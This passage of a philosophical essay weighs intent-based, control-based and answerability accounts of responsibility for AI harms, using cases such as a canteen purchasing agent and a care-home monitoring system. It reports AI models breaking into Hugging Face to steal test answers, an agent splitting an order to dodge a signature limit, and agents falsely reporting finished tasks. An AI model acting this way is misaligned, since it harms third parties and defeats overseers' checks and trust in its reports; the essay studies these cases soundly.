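Hilbert is right that people make decisions throughout the process, and the scheme helps identify whose decisions to examine. It is weaker as an argument that responsibility follows intention. A decision may be intentional under one description, such as choosing a training objective, but not under the description that matters, such as harming a child. Hilbert accepts that hardly anyone intends the harmful output. He requires instead that people's deliberate decisions made that category of harm a foreseeable risk. A brewery that sells contaminated beer has also made a series of deliberate decisions, but lawyers would normally call its fault negligence.

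The last layer fits the article's title least well, because failing to monitor a system after its release is a failure to exercise control and need not involve any intention.

Hilbert thinks the chain of human intentions would break only if a system could replace its own objective with one that did not derive from any person, and he says no existing system can. When one model scores another during training, he thinks the chain is longer but unbroken. That may be true, but a longer chain can carry less information. Someone who tells an AI system to build a better model has intended very little about how the new model will behave.

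Hilbert also identifies four practical gaps: dividing responsibility among several companies, proving fault inside an opaque model, dealing with harms that appear after release, and getting a remedy without years of litigation. His main solution to opacity is to presume a system defective if it causes a foreseeable kind of harm, unless the company can show that it took adequate care. These proposals would help injured people even if his theory of intention were wrong. Hilbert discloses that he has given expert testimony in litigation over social media algorithms and AI.

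### Three cases

An intent-based account works best when someone builds a system to do harm. The designer of Johnson's infecting program wanted it to break into computers. The designer is responsible even though the program found its own way in, just as a gang leader who orders a robbery is responsible even if the gang chooses the door. The account can also distinguish a malicious user from a developer who meant no harm. Hilbert would shift responsibility towards the user if the user's instructions were the main cause of the damage and the user got around reasonable safeguards, but not if the safeguards were poor.

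Harm caused as a side effect is a harder case. Hilbert cites a program that American health providers used to decide which patients should get extra care. Tools of this kind affect about 200 million people a year. Its designers used past healthcare costs as a stand-in for medical need, and the program gave Black patients less access to extra care than equally sick White patients. The designers would have been just as successful without this bias, so by Duff's test they did not intend it.

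Whether they are to blame depends on what they knew. If they realised that past spending would understate the needs of Black patients and used it anyway, then in Duff's terms they disadvantaged those patients intentionally. If this never occurred to them, they were at most negligent. Hilbert can say that they deliberately chose cost as the target, but that is true in both cases.

Hilbert's list also includes a hiring system from 2020 that, according to the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, automatically rejected women over 54 and men over 59. Such exact cut-offs suggest that somebody wanted to exclude older applicants.

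The Hugging Face incident is the hardest case because the models adopted a harmful means that nobody had chosen. Hilbert notes that investigators recovered about 17,600 actions from the four-and-a-half-day campaign. He argues that OpenAI is more responsible because it had disabled safety controls and given the models the sole task of scoring well. In support, he quotes Anscombe's remark that it is nonsense to deny intending the means you take to your end.

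The quotation does not fit this case because Anscombe was writing about means that people choose themselves, and nobody at OpenAI chose to break into Hugging Face. Someone can tell a courier to arrive by noon without intending the courier to run a red light.

The break-in also defeated the purpose of the test, since a model that steals the answers has not shown that it can solve the task. In this respect OpenAI resembles a surgeon in one of Duff's examples, who performs a dangerous operation to save a patient. If the patient dies, the surgeon has not killed him intentionally, even if she knew that he would probably die, because she was trying to prevent his death. But the operation is the patient's only chance of survival, while Hugging Face had nothing to gain from OpenAI's test. OpenAI had also left available protections off. Duff says that whether a bomber who gives a warning kills intentionally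 depends partly on how adequate her precautions were. If so, we cannot determine what OpenAI did intentionally only from what its staff wanted.

### Does choosing a risk mean intending the harm?

Developers choose objectives, training data and levels of risk. An intent-based account would be easier to apply to them if making these choices amounted to intending the consequences. The philosopher Roderick Chisholm came close to this view. He held that if you shoot a stag knowing that the shot will also kill the king, you intend to bring about both deaths together, and the king's death is at least part of what you intend.

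Duff thinks this wrongly implies that you fire partly in order to kill the king. He prefers to say that you intend to shoot the stag even though the king will die. Most decisions about AI fit this description well. A company that knows its chatbot sometimes gives dangerous advice intends to release it despite that risk. It intends to expose people to the danger, though it doesn't intend the advice, and it can be asked to justify doing so. Duff cites a British judge, Lord Hailsham, who went further and argued that intending to expose someone to a serious risk of death is morally no different from intending to kill them.

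The choice to accept a risk is clearest when safer designs exist. Hilbert points to a child-safety benchmark on which models' scores for avoiding emotional grooming and manipulation range from 0% for Grok 4 to 90% for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. He concludes that poor scores reflect commercial choices. The range suggests that better results were achievable, but GPT-5.4 scored 77%, and the drop from GPT-5.2 could have been an unwanted effect of training rather than anyone's decision.

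Scale adds a further complication, because a tiny risk to each user can become a near certainty that someone will be harmed. OpenAI has estimated that 0.07% of its weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 900 million users, that is 630,000 people a week. OpenAI therefore cannot claim to be unaware of such users, although the figure does not show that ChatGPT made any of them ill.

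People can know that some harm is statistically certain without intending it. In a pamphlet excerpted in God and the Good Life's *Anscombe's Intention*, Anscombe considers an army that attacks weapons factories as carefully as it can, knowing that it will kill some innocent people. She does not consider that murder, but she adds that "unscrupulousness in considering the possibilities turns it into murder." Her qualification makes the moral difference depend on how seriously people think about the risk before they act.

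### Makers who take care not to know

If blame depends on what people intended or knew, companies seem to have a reason to find out as little as possible. A developer that tests its medical software for racial bias may find some, and will be to blame if it sells the software anyway, while one that avoids testing can truthfully say it did not know about any bias. The main objection to intent-based accounts is that they appear to reward the second developer, whose conduct is more dangerous.

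Defenders can answer that the ignorant developer is often reckless. A company can know that untested medical software might be biased. If it then decides not to test, it knowingly takes that risk with other people's health.

Companies that suspect a specific problem are in an even worse position. Lawyers call it wilful blindness when someone strongly suspects a fact and deliberately avoids confirming it, and courts often treat this as equivalent to knowledge. The moral reasoning is similar. Managers who cancel a test because they expect bad results care more about having an excuse than about the people who may get hurt. An intent-based account can condemn this bad quality of will even though the managers did not know the results.

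Neither answer covers people who never thought about the risk. Duff reports that the judge Lord Diplock tried to include them by arguing that giving no thought to an obvious risk can be as blameworthy as taking it consciously. English courts have since abandoned his rule for criminal damage, but the moral argument is still plausible in some cases. If a company builds a chatbot for children and nobody asks whether it could harm a child, the omission suggests that nobody cared much about the children's safety.

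The argument is less persuasive when the risk is not obvious, or when knowledge of it is scattered, as it was inside OpenAI before the July incident. There is no evidence that anyone there left the monitoring software off to remain ignorant. To call the company wilfully blind, one would have to find somebody who suspected the danger and chose not to look, or explain how a company can be wilfully blind when none of its employees is.

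Some carelessness also seems to involve no ill will or indifference. In *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31*, Speaks (2004) discusses a professor who calls a student's comment the stupidest he has ever heard, without realising that this is rude. Speaks suggests that people may be responsible for effects they did not bring about intentionally if they should have known about them. Similarly, an engineer who cares a great deal about safety might forget to switch on a monitor at the end of an exhausting week, and damage might result. She wanted no harm, suspected none and disregarded no one's interests, yet she could easily have prevented the damage. Defenders of an intent-based account must either excuse her or find her fault somewhere other than in her will.

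## The case for tracing responsibility to control

On a control-based account, the tired engineer who forgot to switch on the monitor is clearly at least partly responsible for the damage, because she could have switched it on. Control also explains why nobody blames a driver whose well-maintained brakes suddenly fail. It is harder to say what control consists of, especially when a machine makes the decisions that lead to the harm.

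### Guidance control

Many philosophers start from a theory that John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza published in 1998. In *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)*, Fischer (2006) distinguishes two kinds of control. People have regulative control if they could have done something else. They have guidance control if they actually guide what they do, whether or not they had an alternative. Suppose a driver turns left to go home, unaware that a fault in the steering would have forced the car left anyway. She could not have turned right, but she steered the car herself. Fischer thinks responsibility requires only guidance control.

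A person has guidance control over an act if the decision-making process, or "mechanism", that produces it is the person's own and is moderately responsive to reasons.

People make a mechanism their own by coming to believe, on good evidence, that their choices affect the world and that others may fairly praise or blame them for the effects. Someone who knowingly settles an important question by tossing a coin has adopted that method and cannot blame the coin for the result. A brainwashed person, by contrast, acts on a mechanism that someone else installed.

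Todd and Tognazzini (2008), in *A Problem for Guidance Control*, explain the other requirement with the example of a person who buys a concert ticket for $50. It has two parts:

- *Regular receptivity*: in a range of other situations, the buyer would recognise a good reason not to buy, and these situations form an understandable pattern. Someone who can see that $5 million is too much for a ticket but not that $6 million is too much would fail.
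- *Weak reactivity*: in at least one possible situation, the buyer would recognise a good reason not to buy and would refrain for that reason. One is enough because Fischer and Ravizza believe that a mechanism that can act on one such reason can act on any.

Todd and Tognazzini think this test is too lenient. They imagine a man, Tony, who slaps you to amuse a friend. Tony recognises everyone else's pain as a reason not to slap them, but he is incapable of seeing yours that way. He passes the test because he responds to so many other reasons, yet it seems unfair to blame him for ignoring a reason he could not see. One remedy they consider is to require that the person be able to recognise the specific reason that counted against the act. The same point applies to machines, which may respond well to thousands of considerations but miss the one that counts against what they are doing.

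People can also be responsible for things they do when they have no control. In *The Truth about Tracing*, Fischer and Tognazzini (2009) describe Dan, who gets drunk at a party and runs over a pedestrian on the drive home because his reflexes are impaired. Dan is responsible because he controlled whether he got drunk, and everyone should know what alcohol does to drivers. Philosophers call this step back to an earlier act *tracing*. It requires that the person controlled the earlier act and could reasonably have foreseen where it might lead.

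### Meaningful human control

In the debate about autonomous weapons, many governments and campaigners agreed that people should keep "meaningful human control" over the use of force, but disagreed about what that meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, used guidance control to define the term. They treated the machine as part of the mechanism through which people act, and asked what would make that larger mechanism respond to reasons and count as the people's own.

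Having a person involved is not enough. Someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on contributes to the result but has no basis for deciding when not to press. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set two necessary conditions instead:

- *Tracking*: the system must demonstrably and verifiably respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, however many devices or layers of software separate people from the effects.
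- *Tracing*: at least one person who helps to design, program, operate or deploy the system must understand, or be in a position to understand, two things. One is what the system can do and what effects its use may have. The other is that people may legitimately hold them to account for those effects, given their role.

Tracking depends on what the system would do if things were different. One image classifier seemed to tell wolves from huskies very well, but most of the wolf pictures had snow in the background, and the classifier was tracking snow rather than wolves. Its answers had been right, but it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

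The reasons can be those of someone other than the system's user. An automated car should follow the traffic laws that a legislature has passed, even if its owner interprets them differently. The reasons also do not have to be good. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a commander who carries out an unlawful attack by deliberately using a weapon that cannot obey the laws of war. They consider the weapon to be under meaningful human control because it does what the commander wants and the commander understands it. This makes sense if the aim is to find out who is guilty, but it also means that a system under meaningful human control can still be very dangerous.

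### An AI agent with a purchasing account

Suppose a company that runs school canteens gives an AI agent access to its purchasing account. The agent compares prices, orders food and equipment, and pays the suppliers. Any purchase above $5,000 needs the purchasing manager's signature.

To satisfy the tracking condition, the agent has to respond to several reasons: the canteens need food on time, the company wants to keep costs down, some of the children have allergies, and the signature rule is there to prevent fraud and expensive mistakes. The test for tracking is whether the agent changes what it does when one of these facts changes. If the usual cooking oil sells out and the cheapest substitute contains peanut oil, the agent should choose another or ask someone. If it buys the substitute because of the price, it was never tracking the children's safety, even if all its earlier orders were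 harmless. If it splits an $18,000 freezer purchase into four orders of $4,500, it is tracking the number in the signature rule but not the reason for the rule.

The purchasing manager is the obvious candidate for satisfying the tracing condition. To satisfy it, she has to know, or be able to find out, that the agent can split orders and that it may not recognise a dangerous ingredient. She also has to realise that parents and her employer may fairly hold her to account for what it buys.

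But suppose the engineer who set up the agent knows that it can split orders but doesn't think he is responsible for purchasing. The manager accepts that purchasing is her job but believes the software enforces the limit. Together they have the understanding that the tracing condition requires, but neither has all of it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same problem in the military, where programmers know a weapon's limits and commanders overestimate it, and conclude that there is arguably a responsibility gap. Something similar may have happened at OpenAI, where knowledge of the danger was spread among different people before the July incident.

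The conclusion is too quick. Somebody at the canteen company had control over the decision to give the agent the account, and did so without making sure that anyone both understood the agent and accepted responsibility for it. The failure of tracing shows that the company has lost meaningful control of its purchasing, but somebody may still be to blame for that loss. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven themselves provide a basis for this reply when they argue that users have a duty to check beforehand whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, and that designers have a duty to make such checks reasonably easy.

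### Four properties for designers

Tracking and tracing are too abstract to guide an engineer. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, propose four more practical properties, which they illustrate with automated cars and software that scores job interviews. The canteen company could apply them like this:

| Property | The purchasing agent |
|---|---|
| People have defined the situations in which the system can and ought to operate, and it stays within them | It buys only food and kitchen equipment, only from approved suppliers, and nothing without a full list of ingredients |
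| The people and the AI system have compatible pictures of the task, their roles and each other's limits | The manager and the agent both apply the $5,000 limit to a whole purchase, not to each invoice |
| People have enough ability and authority to act on their responsibility | The manager can cancel an order before it ships, and has the time and information to judge it |
| The system's actions are linked to people who are aware of their moral responsibility | Each order can be matched to the person who set the rules behind it, and that person knew they would have to answer for them |

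The property concerning ability and authority comes with a rule that nobody should have more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability. In the hiring example, a manager has the final say over whom to employ but may simply sign off on the software's recommendations. A manager who does this has authority without the ability to use it well.

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that the last property is more demanding than the original tracing condition. It requires a record of the relevant human decisions, so that an investigator can work backwards from any consequence to the people behind it. They arrived at the four properties by brainstorming across several disciplines and did not test whether systems that have them cause less harm.

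The rule of proportion also lets a company give its staff very little authority over an AI system and then hold them responsible for very little. To close this loophole, one has to say how much control people should have.

### Control gaps

Hindriks and Veluwenkamp make that question central. They had already argued that harm from an autonomous machine is either blameless or indirectly somebody's fault. In *Artificial agents*, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024) add that the very idea of a responsibility gap is incoherent. They define it as a case in which blame is fitting for something an artificial agent did, but it is impossible to blame any human being for it. Their argument is short:

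1. If blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame someone.
2. There can be a reason to do something only if it is possible to do it.
3. So if blame is fitting, it is possible to blame someone.
4. A responsibility gap would require blame to be both fitting and impossible, so there cannot be one.

The argument must also assume that the machine itself is not open to blame, which most philosophers would grant for present machines. Otherwise blame could be fitting even though no human deserved any. A more serious limitation is that the argument works only against this definition of a gap. Da Silva defines a gap as a mismatch between theory and intuition, and people can coherently have the intuition that there is more responsibility than a theory can account for.

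Veluwenkamp and Hindriks also try to explain why those intuitions mislead people. One reason is that the designers, manufacturers and regulators who made the machine's behaviour possible are usually far from the scene, so people overlook them. Another is that people compare the machine with the wrong thing, as when Sparrow compares his autonomous bomber with a human pilot. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks reply that a machine without moral understanding is more like a young child, whom nobody would charge with a war crime. This is a good reason not to blame the machine, but it is consistent with blaming whoever armed it.

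They think the real problem is a *control gap*. An agent has a control gap if it exercises less moral control than it ought to possess, or at least imitate. Moral control, which Fischer and Ravizza call guidance control, is the ability to recognise moral reasons and act on them. Present machines lack it, so their makers have to get them to behave as if they had it. The gap is in the machine, but it usually also means that the people around the machine have less control over it than they ought to have.

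How much control a machine needs depends on the risk it poses. A drunk driver exposes others to an unacceptable risk. A careful driver dazzled by the sun may also kill someone, but the risk was acceptable and the driver is not to blame. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke (2024) object in *Responsibility Before Freedom* that this approach would make a machine acceptable as soon as it made fewer mistakes than people. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks answer that the standard for machines may be higher, because people might forgive a flaw that is part of being human but not a similar flaw that engineers could have removed.

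On this view, the canteen company's agent has a control gap from the day it starts work without a reliable way of recognising allergens, even if it never buys the wrong oil. Those who set it up are already at fault, and if a child falls ill they are indirectly to blame for that too. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks list four ways to close a control gap:

- turn the machine into a genuine moral agent, which nobody knows how to do for a purchasing agent
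- give its operators meaningful human control
- add technical barriers, such as a payment system that detects split orders
- restrict where and how it operates, through company rules or the law

This approach has the advantage of identifying faults before anyone gets hurt. Its weakness is that what counts as a fault depends almost entirely on what counts as an acceptable risk. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks expect regulators to set the standards, which does not help much where regulators have not yet done so.

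In *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, Veluwenkamp (2025) is more conciliatory and proposes replacing the defective concept of a responsibility gap with two better ones. An *epistemic responsibility gap* exists when it is hard to identify who is to blame. A *control misalignment* exists when control is not distributed as it should be. If the canteen company cannot find out who raised the agent's spending limit, it has an epistemic gap, which better records would close. If the software supplier can raise the limit and the purchasing manager cannot lower it, control is misaligned, and better records would not fix that.

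The distinction also clarifies the Hugging Face incident. It is still unclear who at OpenAI should have recognised the danger, which is an epistemic gap. But the company's failure to run its monitoring software on the test was a failure of control, and would remain one even if everyone's part in it were known.

### Control in advance

AI agents make meaningful human control harder to achieve. A manager who approves every step defeats the purpose of having an agent, while one who checks only the monthly totals may discover a problem after the damage is done. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, September 2026) proposes that people should exercise much of their control before the agent acts.

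The person in charge writes a *normative agenda*, which sets out the agent's purposes, what it may and may not do, what it should weigh when the rules don't settle a case, and when it must hand a decision back to a person. The agent then works within the agenda. Afterwards the person inspects what it did, revises the agenda and repeats the process.

In their main example, the head of a research group lets an agent manage her correspondence. Over a week it declines several meetings, each for a good reason. But it mostly turns away students, who tend to ask at short notice. The agent has responded to the reasons relevant to each meeting but missed her broader commitment to mentoring. Baum and colleagues call such plans, values and commitments *distal reasons*. She could have approved every refusal individually without noticing the pattern. If her agenda had mentioned supervising students, the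 agent might have kept time for them. If she hadn't thought to mention it, the inspection could reveal the problem and she could add supervision to the agenda.

This is real control only if the agenda expresses reasons and not just a list of rules, the person can compare the agent's record with it, and changes take effect quickly and reliably. If a high-risk system cannot meet these requirements, Baum and colleagues think nobody should deploy it yet.

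Their scheme also helps determine who is at fault. If the research leader writes a careless agenda or never inspects the results, she is at fault. If the agent disregards a good agenda, its provider must answer for that. Baum and colleagues add that the leader must explain herself even if she did everything right, which goes beyond blaming people for what they controlled.

Baum and colleagues' proposal is philosophical, and they have not tested it on working agents. Inspection may be its weak point. They cite a study by Shapira and colleagues in which AI agents reported completing tasks that they had not completed. They also accept that agendas and inspections can be carried out only for show, to satisfy a regulator. They limit their analysis of responsibility to a single person in charge, so it would need to be extended to cover an incident like the one in July, where many people shared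 the oversight and the agents exchanged messages.

### How much control is enough

Control comes in degrees, but decisions about blame are often yes-or-no. A court convicts or acquits, and an employer dismisses a manager or keeps her. A control-based account therefore seems to need a threshold for how much control makes someone responsible, and it is not obvious what would determine that threshold.

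Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that how much control is enough depends on the context. They suggest, for instance, that a robot in healthcare should respond more readily to signs of distress than one in a shop. People therefore have to set the threshold according to what is at stake, and they would still have to do so if researchers managed to express control as a number. This is a limitation, but "reasonable care" has no natural threshold either, and courts apply it every day.

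The case of Tony suggests that responsibility depends on whether a person had a realistic chance of preventing the kind of harm that occurred, not on their total amount of control. Suppose the purchasing manager can cancel any order except those the agent places at night, 1% of the total. If one of those orders makes a child ill, her control over the other 99% is irrelevant. Even a formal power to intervene can give her much less of a chance to prevent harm than it seems to, because people's attention drifts when they monitor automated systems, as Baum and colleagues note.

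### Harms that nobody could foresee

Tracing works for drunk drivers because everyone knows that drinking makes driving dangerous. The philosopher Manuel Vargas argues that it fails in other cases where people still seem responsible. Fischer and Tognazzini discuss his example of Jeff, who at 15 deliberately makes himself rude and inconsiderate because he thinks it will attract girls. Many years later, as a manager, Jeff cruelly dismisses a group of employees. Suppose that by now he cannot help being a jerk. He seems responsible for his cruelty, but at 15 he could not have foreseen dismissing these employees.

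Fischer and Tognazzini question whether Jeff has lost control, since even habitual jerks can usually behave better. They also argue that even if he has, he did not need to foresee the dismissals, only that he would treat some people badly. A 15-year-old who sets out to become a jerk can reasonably be expected to know that. This is close to Lauwaert and Oimann's view that foreseeing the kind of accident is enough.

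This answer creates a new difficulty, because almost any harm is foreseeable if described vaguely enough. Everyone who releases an AI system knows that something might go wrong. One way to set a limit is to count only foresight that would have helped the person take precautions. A developer who knows only that AI can be harmful does not know what to change, but one who knows that a model with strong hacking skills may attack computers outside a test can isolate the test better and monitor the model. By this standard, responsibility can be traced to the people who planned OpenAI's test if they could reasonably have foreseen that risk. It cannot be traced to people whose system did a kind of harm that no reasonable precaution would have addressed, and a defender of control should accept that they are not to blame.

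### Control that people give up

A company that lets an AI agent act without supervision might say afterwards that it had no control over what the agent did. If that excused the company, the best way to avoid responsibility would be to give up as much control as possible.

Tracing rules out this excuse, because giving up control is itself a human act. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks point out that anyone who sets up a machine to escape blame is indirectly to blame for what it does. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke reach a similar result by arguing that machines cannot have their own right to act, because they cannot recognise that right in others or be punished. In their view, users instead lend a machine their own right to act. *Closing the Responsibility Gap*, a paper from December 2025, proposes allocating responsibility according to people's "prerequisite control" and the personal benefits they expected.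 Both criteria fit the canteen company, which chose to hand over its account and hoped to save money.

But giving up control is often the right thing to do. In a split-second emergency, airline pilots defer by default to their plane's collision-avoidance system. A pilot who does so may be acting as responsibly as anyone could, and if the planes collide anyway, the pilot is not to blame merely for giving up control. Van den Hoven argues that pilots should find out beforehand whether a system will let them do their duty, but they also have to rely on engineers and inspectors. If an engineer or inspector has failed to do their job, responsibility may fall on them instead.

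Whether someone was wrong to give up control depends partly on what they knew, or should have known, about the system they were relying on. A control-based account therefore has to include people's knowledge, even if it leaves out what they wanted to happen.

It also matters whether a person gave up control or had it taken away. If the canteen company removes the purchasing manager's power to cancel orders and asks her to approve 400 of them a day, it has taken control from her, and her signature on an order for the wrong oil is poor evidence that she is to blame.

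## Holding people responsible without intent or direct control

AI systems would cause some harm even if everyone involved took reasonable care. Accounts based on intent excuse people who meant well and disregarded no danger, and accounts based on control excuse people who could not reasonably have prevented the harm. Several philosophers think someone must still answer for such harm.

Their views are easiest to compare on a single case. Suppose a care home puts sensors under its residents' beds, and software uses them to decide when to wake the night carer. The software learns how each resident usually moves, so it doesn't wake the carer whenever someone turns over. The developer tested the software thoroughly, a regulator approved it, and in trials it missed fewer emergencies than hourly rounds did. The manager buys it and stops the rounds. A year later she orders new mattresses, which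 transmit less movement. The software adjusts to the fainter signals, and one night it mistakes a resident's seizure for ordinary restlessness. The carer, who switched the system on that evening as usual, sleeps through the seizure, and the resident dies. Everyone knew that the system could miss an emergency, but nobody foresaw that a mattress could be the reason, and nobody was careless.

### Answering for bad luck

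The philosopher Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Most people would be appalled if the driver called it bad luck and went on to his next delivery. Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, explains this reaction by arguing that the driver is *strictly morally answerable*. On Kiener's account, people are answerable for a harm if they caused or contributed to it and already had an obligation to guard against that kind of harm. All drivers have an obligation to avoid hitting people, so this one is answerable even though he did everything the obligation required. The child's parents may demand an explanation from him. Perhaps he can say only that he did his best and it was not enough, but he owes them that explanation even if they already know he drove carefully.

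Other philosophers writing on answerability usually hold that people answer only for what reflects their judgement. David Shoemaker, for example, denies that the lorry driver is answerable. In reply, Kiener draws on the legal philosopher John Gardner, who argued that a reason doesn't disappear when someone fails to act on it. Parents who had a reason to take their children to the beach today, and didn't, now have a reason to take them tomorrow or at least to apologise. Similarly, Kiener thinks the driver's obligation to protect pedestrians still requires something of him after the accident. A large part of this is answering to the victim's parents, and refusing would add disrespect to their loss.

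Gardner's principle doesn't quite fit the driver's case, because it concerns people who fail to do what they had reason to do, and Kiener concedes that the driver met his obligation. Kiener appeals instead to the difference between what the driver's precautions were for and what happened. He offers this argument as the best explanation of such cases, not as a proof. The rival explanation, that the driver should speak to the parents out of kindness, doesn't explain why they may demand it of him in particular. They would have no similar claim on a witness, even one who could give them a better account of the accident.

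### Too many responsible people

In the care home, nearly everyone meets Kiener's conditions. The engineers, the testers, the official who approved the software, the manager and the carer all contributed to the death, and all had some duty to guard against missed emergencies. The mattress maker also contributed but had no such duty. Kiener concludes that AI produces *responsibility abundance* rather than a responsibility gap, meaning that many people are responsible.

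Kiener excludes people whose mistakes didn't contribute to the harm. Suppose an operator's settings crash an automated car, and a fault in the developer's backup system would have crashed it a moment later. On his account, only the operator is answerable for the crash. This makes answerability partly a matter of luck, but Kiener can accept that more easily than most, since his argument starts from the case of a driver who was merely unlucky.

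Kiener argues that abundance creates its own dilemma. Nobody has the means to call so many people to account, but singling out a few would be arbitrary and unjust. The second claim seems overstated, since Kiener allows that people with a higher degree of responsibility may have a stronger obligation to answer, and that it may be appropriate to approach them first. The dead resident's family would have good reason to start with the manager, who chose both the software and the mattresses.

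### Moral entanglement

In *Mind the Gap*, Goetze (2022) compares software developers with parents. If a child angrily pours hot gravy into a cousin's lap at a family dinner, the parents are expected to apologise, check that the cousin is unhurt and help clean up. If they only told the child off, as a stranger at the next table might, people would think they had failed to understand something about being a parent. Similar but weaker expectations apply to employees whose company has polluted a river.

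Goetze calls this relationship *moral entanglement*. It arises when it is unclear where a person's own agency ends and the behaviour of someone or something else begins. People entangled with the cause of a harm have a reason to take on some of a culprit's duties, even though they are not culprits. Goetze can therefore agree with Sparrow that the makers of a learning machine are not to blame for what it does, and still expect them to apologise.

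Developers are entangled with their systems in two ways. Their purposes shape what a system does, as Deborah Johnson argued, and even when it learns for itself, they judge when its training is complete. Their profession also puts them in the best position to anticipate harm and correct it. In the care home, the engineers would therefore have to respond first, though Goetze would include the manager who deployed the software. They might owe the family an apology, an explanation and compensation, and they should change the software to prevent the same failure. The same connection entitles them to some credit for the emergencies the software detected.

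The account is less convincing about how much people owe. Goetze thinks an entanglement is stronger when the connection matters more to a person's identity. An engineer who regards programming as a vocation would then owe the family more than a colleague who does it for the money, which is hard to believe. Tying the duties to the job itself would be better, as Goetze's point about the profession suggests.

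### Becoming responsible by choice

Even if Kiener and Goetze are wrong and nobody has to answer for the resident's death, the head of the company that made the software could still tell the family, "I take responsibility." In 2022 Kiener argued that saying this could make it true. *Moral responsibility and artificial intelligence* (Kiener, 2025) treats taking responsibility as a "normative power", an ability to change what people owe one another simply by declaring it.

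A promise, for example, gives the person who receives it some authority over the person who makes it, since only the receiver can release the other from it. Kiener thinks people harmed by a machine have a similar interest in being owed an explanation by someone, which they can insist on or let go. Without that, others treat their loss as a natural misfortune.

Champagne and Tonkens proposed that a commander could accept blame in advance for whatever a military robot does. Kiener objects that blame requires a fault, so nobody can become blameworthy by volunteering. He argues that people can, however, volunteer to answer for a harm, either before or after it happens. He limits this to people who helped to develop or use the system, because a stranger's offer to answer would mean little to the victim's family and might insult them.

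On this view, whoever volunteers to take responsibility for the death is responsible for it, and perhaps nobody will volunteer. Kiener replies that volunteering can be a duty if the harm is severe and nobody else could meaningfully take responsibility. Employers could also make it a condition of certain jobs.

Critics object that people cannot become responsible just by saying they are. Kiener can now reply that if many people are already answerable, a volunteer doesn't have to create any new responsibility. By stepping forward, the volunteer gives the family permission to hold one person answerable without treating that person unfairly. This claim is more plausible, but companies could abuse it by paying a junior employee to volunteer. The family would then get its answers from someone who knows little and can change nothing.

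### Who gave up control, and who stood to gain

*Closing the Responsibility Gap* deals with cases in which no one seems to be responsible for a bad outcome. It proposes that responsibility should then go primarily to people who meet two conditions:

1. They have "intentionally and voluntarily exercised prerequisite control that causally makes the current situation uncontrolled".
2. They expected personal benefits when they exercised that control.

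The care home manager meets the first condition because she chose to replace the rounds with software that would go on learning, and that choice put the later events beyond anyone's control. If she hoped the savings would earn her a bonus, she meets both conditions. The owners of the software company also meet both if they decided to release the product and expected to profit from it. The official who approved it presumably expected no personal benefit, and the carer switched it on because that was her job.

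The proposal rests on the doubtful claim that, in theory, every responsibility gap contains at least one person who meets both conditions. Suppose volunteers wrote the software and gave it to a charity, whose manager adopted it only so that the residents would sleep better. Nobody expected to gain anything, so nobody meets the second condition. Counting the manager's satisfaction as a personal benefit would make the condition exclude hardly anyone, because people expect some satisfaction from almost anything they choose to do. It seems fair that people who take risks for their own gain should bear more of the losses. That is a reason to hold them more responsible, but it doesn't follow that people who expected no gain are not responsible at all.

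### The start button

*The Start Button Problem* (Calderonio, 2025) describes a hypothetical factory where robots build cars and a person's only role is to press a button to start each cycle. One day a part is missing, and the robots improvise a replacement instead of stopping. The car they produce differs from the design.

Calderonio at first allows that holding the person who pressed the button entirely responsible for this car may be too much. But he argues that the robots decided nothing, because they had no power to refuse the program they were carrying out, whereas a person whose alarm clock goes off can still choose to stay in bed. He also rejects Sparrow's comparison with parents, because children grow out of their parents' control, while an AI system always needs someone to activate it, however long it then runs. Anyone who activates one knows that it will act autonomously and may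 make mistakes. Calderonio concludes that this person takes on full responsibility for the output, including when a commander activates a weapon that kills the wrong person.

In the care home, the night carer pressed the button, but she had less say than anyone else, and leaving the system off would have been more dangerous than switching it on. The commander seems responsible because he had a real choice and some idea of the risk, and that description fits the care home's manager much better than the carer. Calderonio could say that the manager really pressed the start button when she decided to adopt the software. He would then have to explain why her decision counts as pressing it and the developer's decision to sell the software does not.

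Long-running systems make responsibility harder to assign. Calderonio is inclined to hold people responsible even for effects that appear months or years after they start a system, but he admits that this does not fit easily with the usual categories of intent, fault and causation.

### Has the question changed?

Matthias and Sparrow asked who is to blame when a learning machine does harm. A critic could object that holding people responsible without intent or direct control answers a different question, and that a family looking for someone to blame will get only an apology or compensation.

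Kiener replies first that answerability is a genuine kind of moral responsibility, so a harm for which people are answerable does not leave a gap. He also replies that if people reliably answered for the harm they caused, it is unclear why anyone would also need blame, and without that need there is no gap. The second reply works well for the care home. Goetze notes that blaming wrongdoers lets them know they behaved badly and pushes them to do better, but no one in that case did wrong.

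In other cases people do need blame, and Kiener allows for it if an inquiry finds a fault. OpenAI's own account of the Hugging Face incident, for example, provided some of the best evidence that the company was at fault.

The complaint is more awkward for Goetze, who dismisses strict liability because it "solves the wrong problem", since moral entanglement doesn't identify anyone to blame either. Goetze replies that it is at least still a moral view. It explains why the family could reasonably resent an engineer who refused to speak to them, even if an insurer had already paid. Taking responsibility at will is simpler to defend, because Kiener chose answerability rather than blame, which he thinks nobody can volunteer for.

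The complaint is strongest against the proposal based on control and benefit. Hoping for a bonus is not wrong, so the benefit condition looks like a fair way to decide who should pay, not a reason to blame anyone. A defender could reply that people may deserve blame for giving up control if the risk was unreasonable. But then they would deserve it whether or not they hoped to gain.

Calderonio does address moral blame, and says that people who start an unpredictable process are open to it. But he blames too many people. By the same reasoning, every careful driver who has an accident is to blame, because they started the engine knowing that accidents happen. He could avoid this by claiming only that such people must answer for the result, which would bring his view close to Kiener's.

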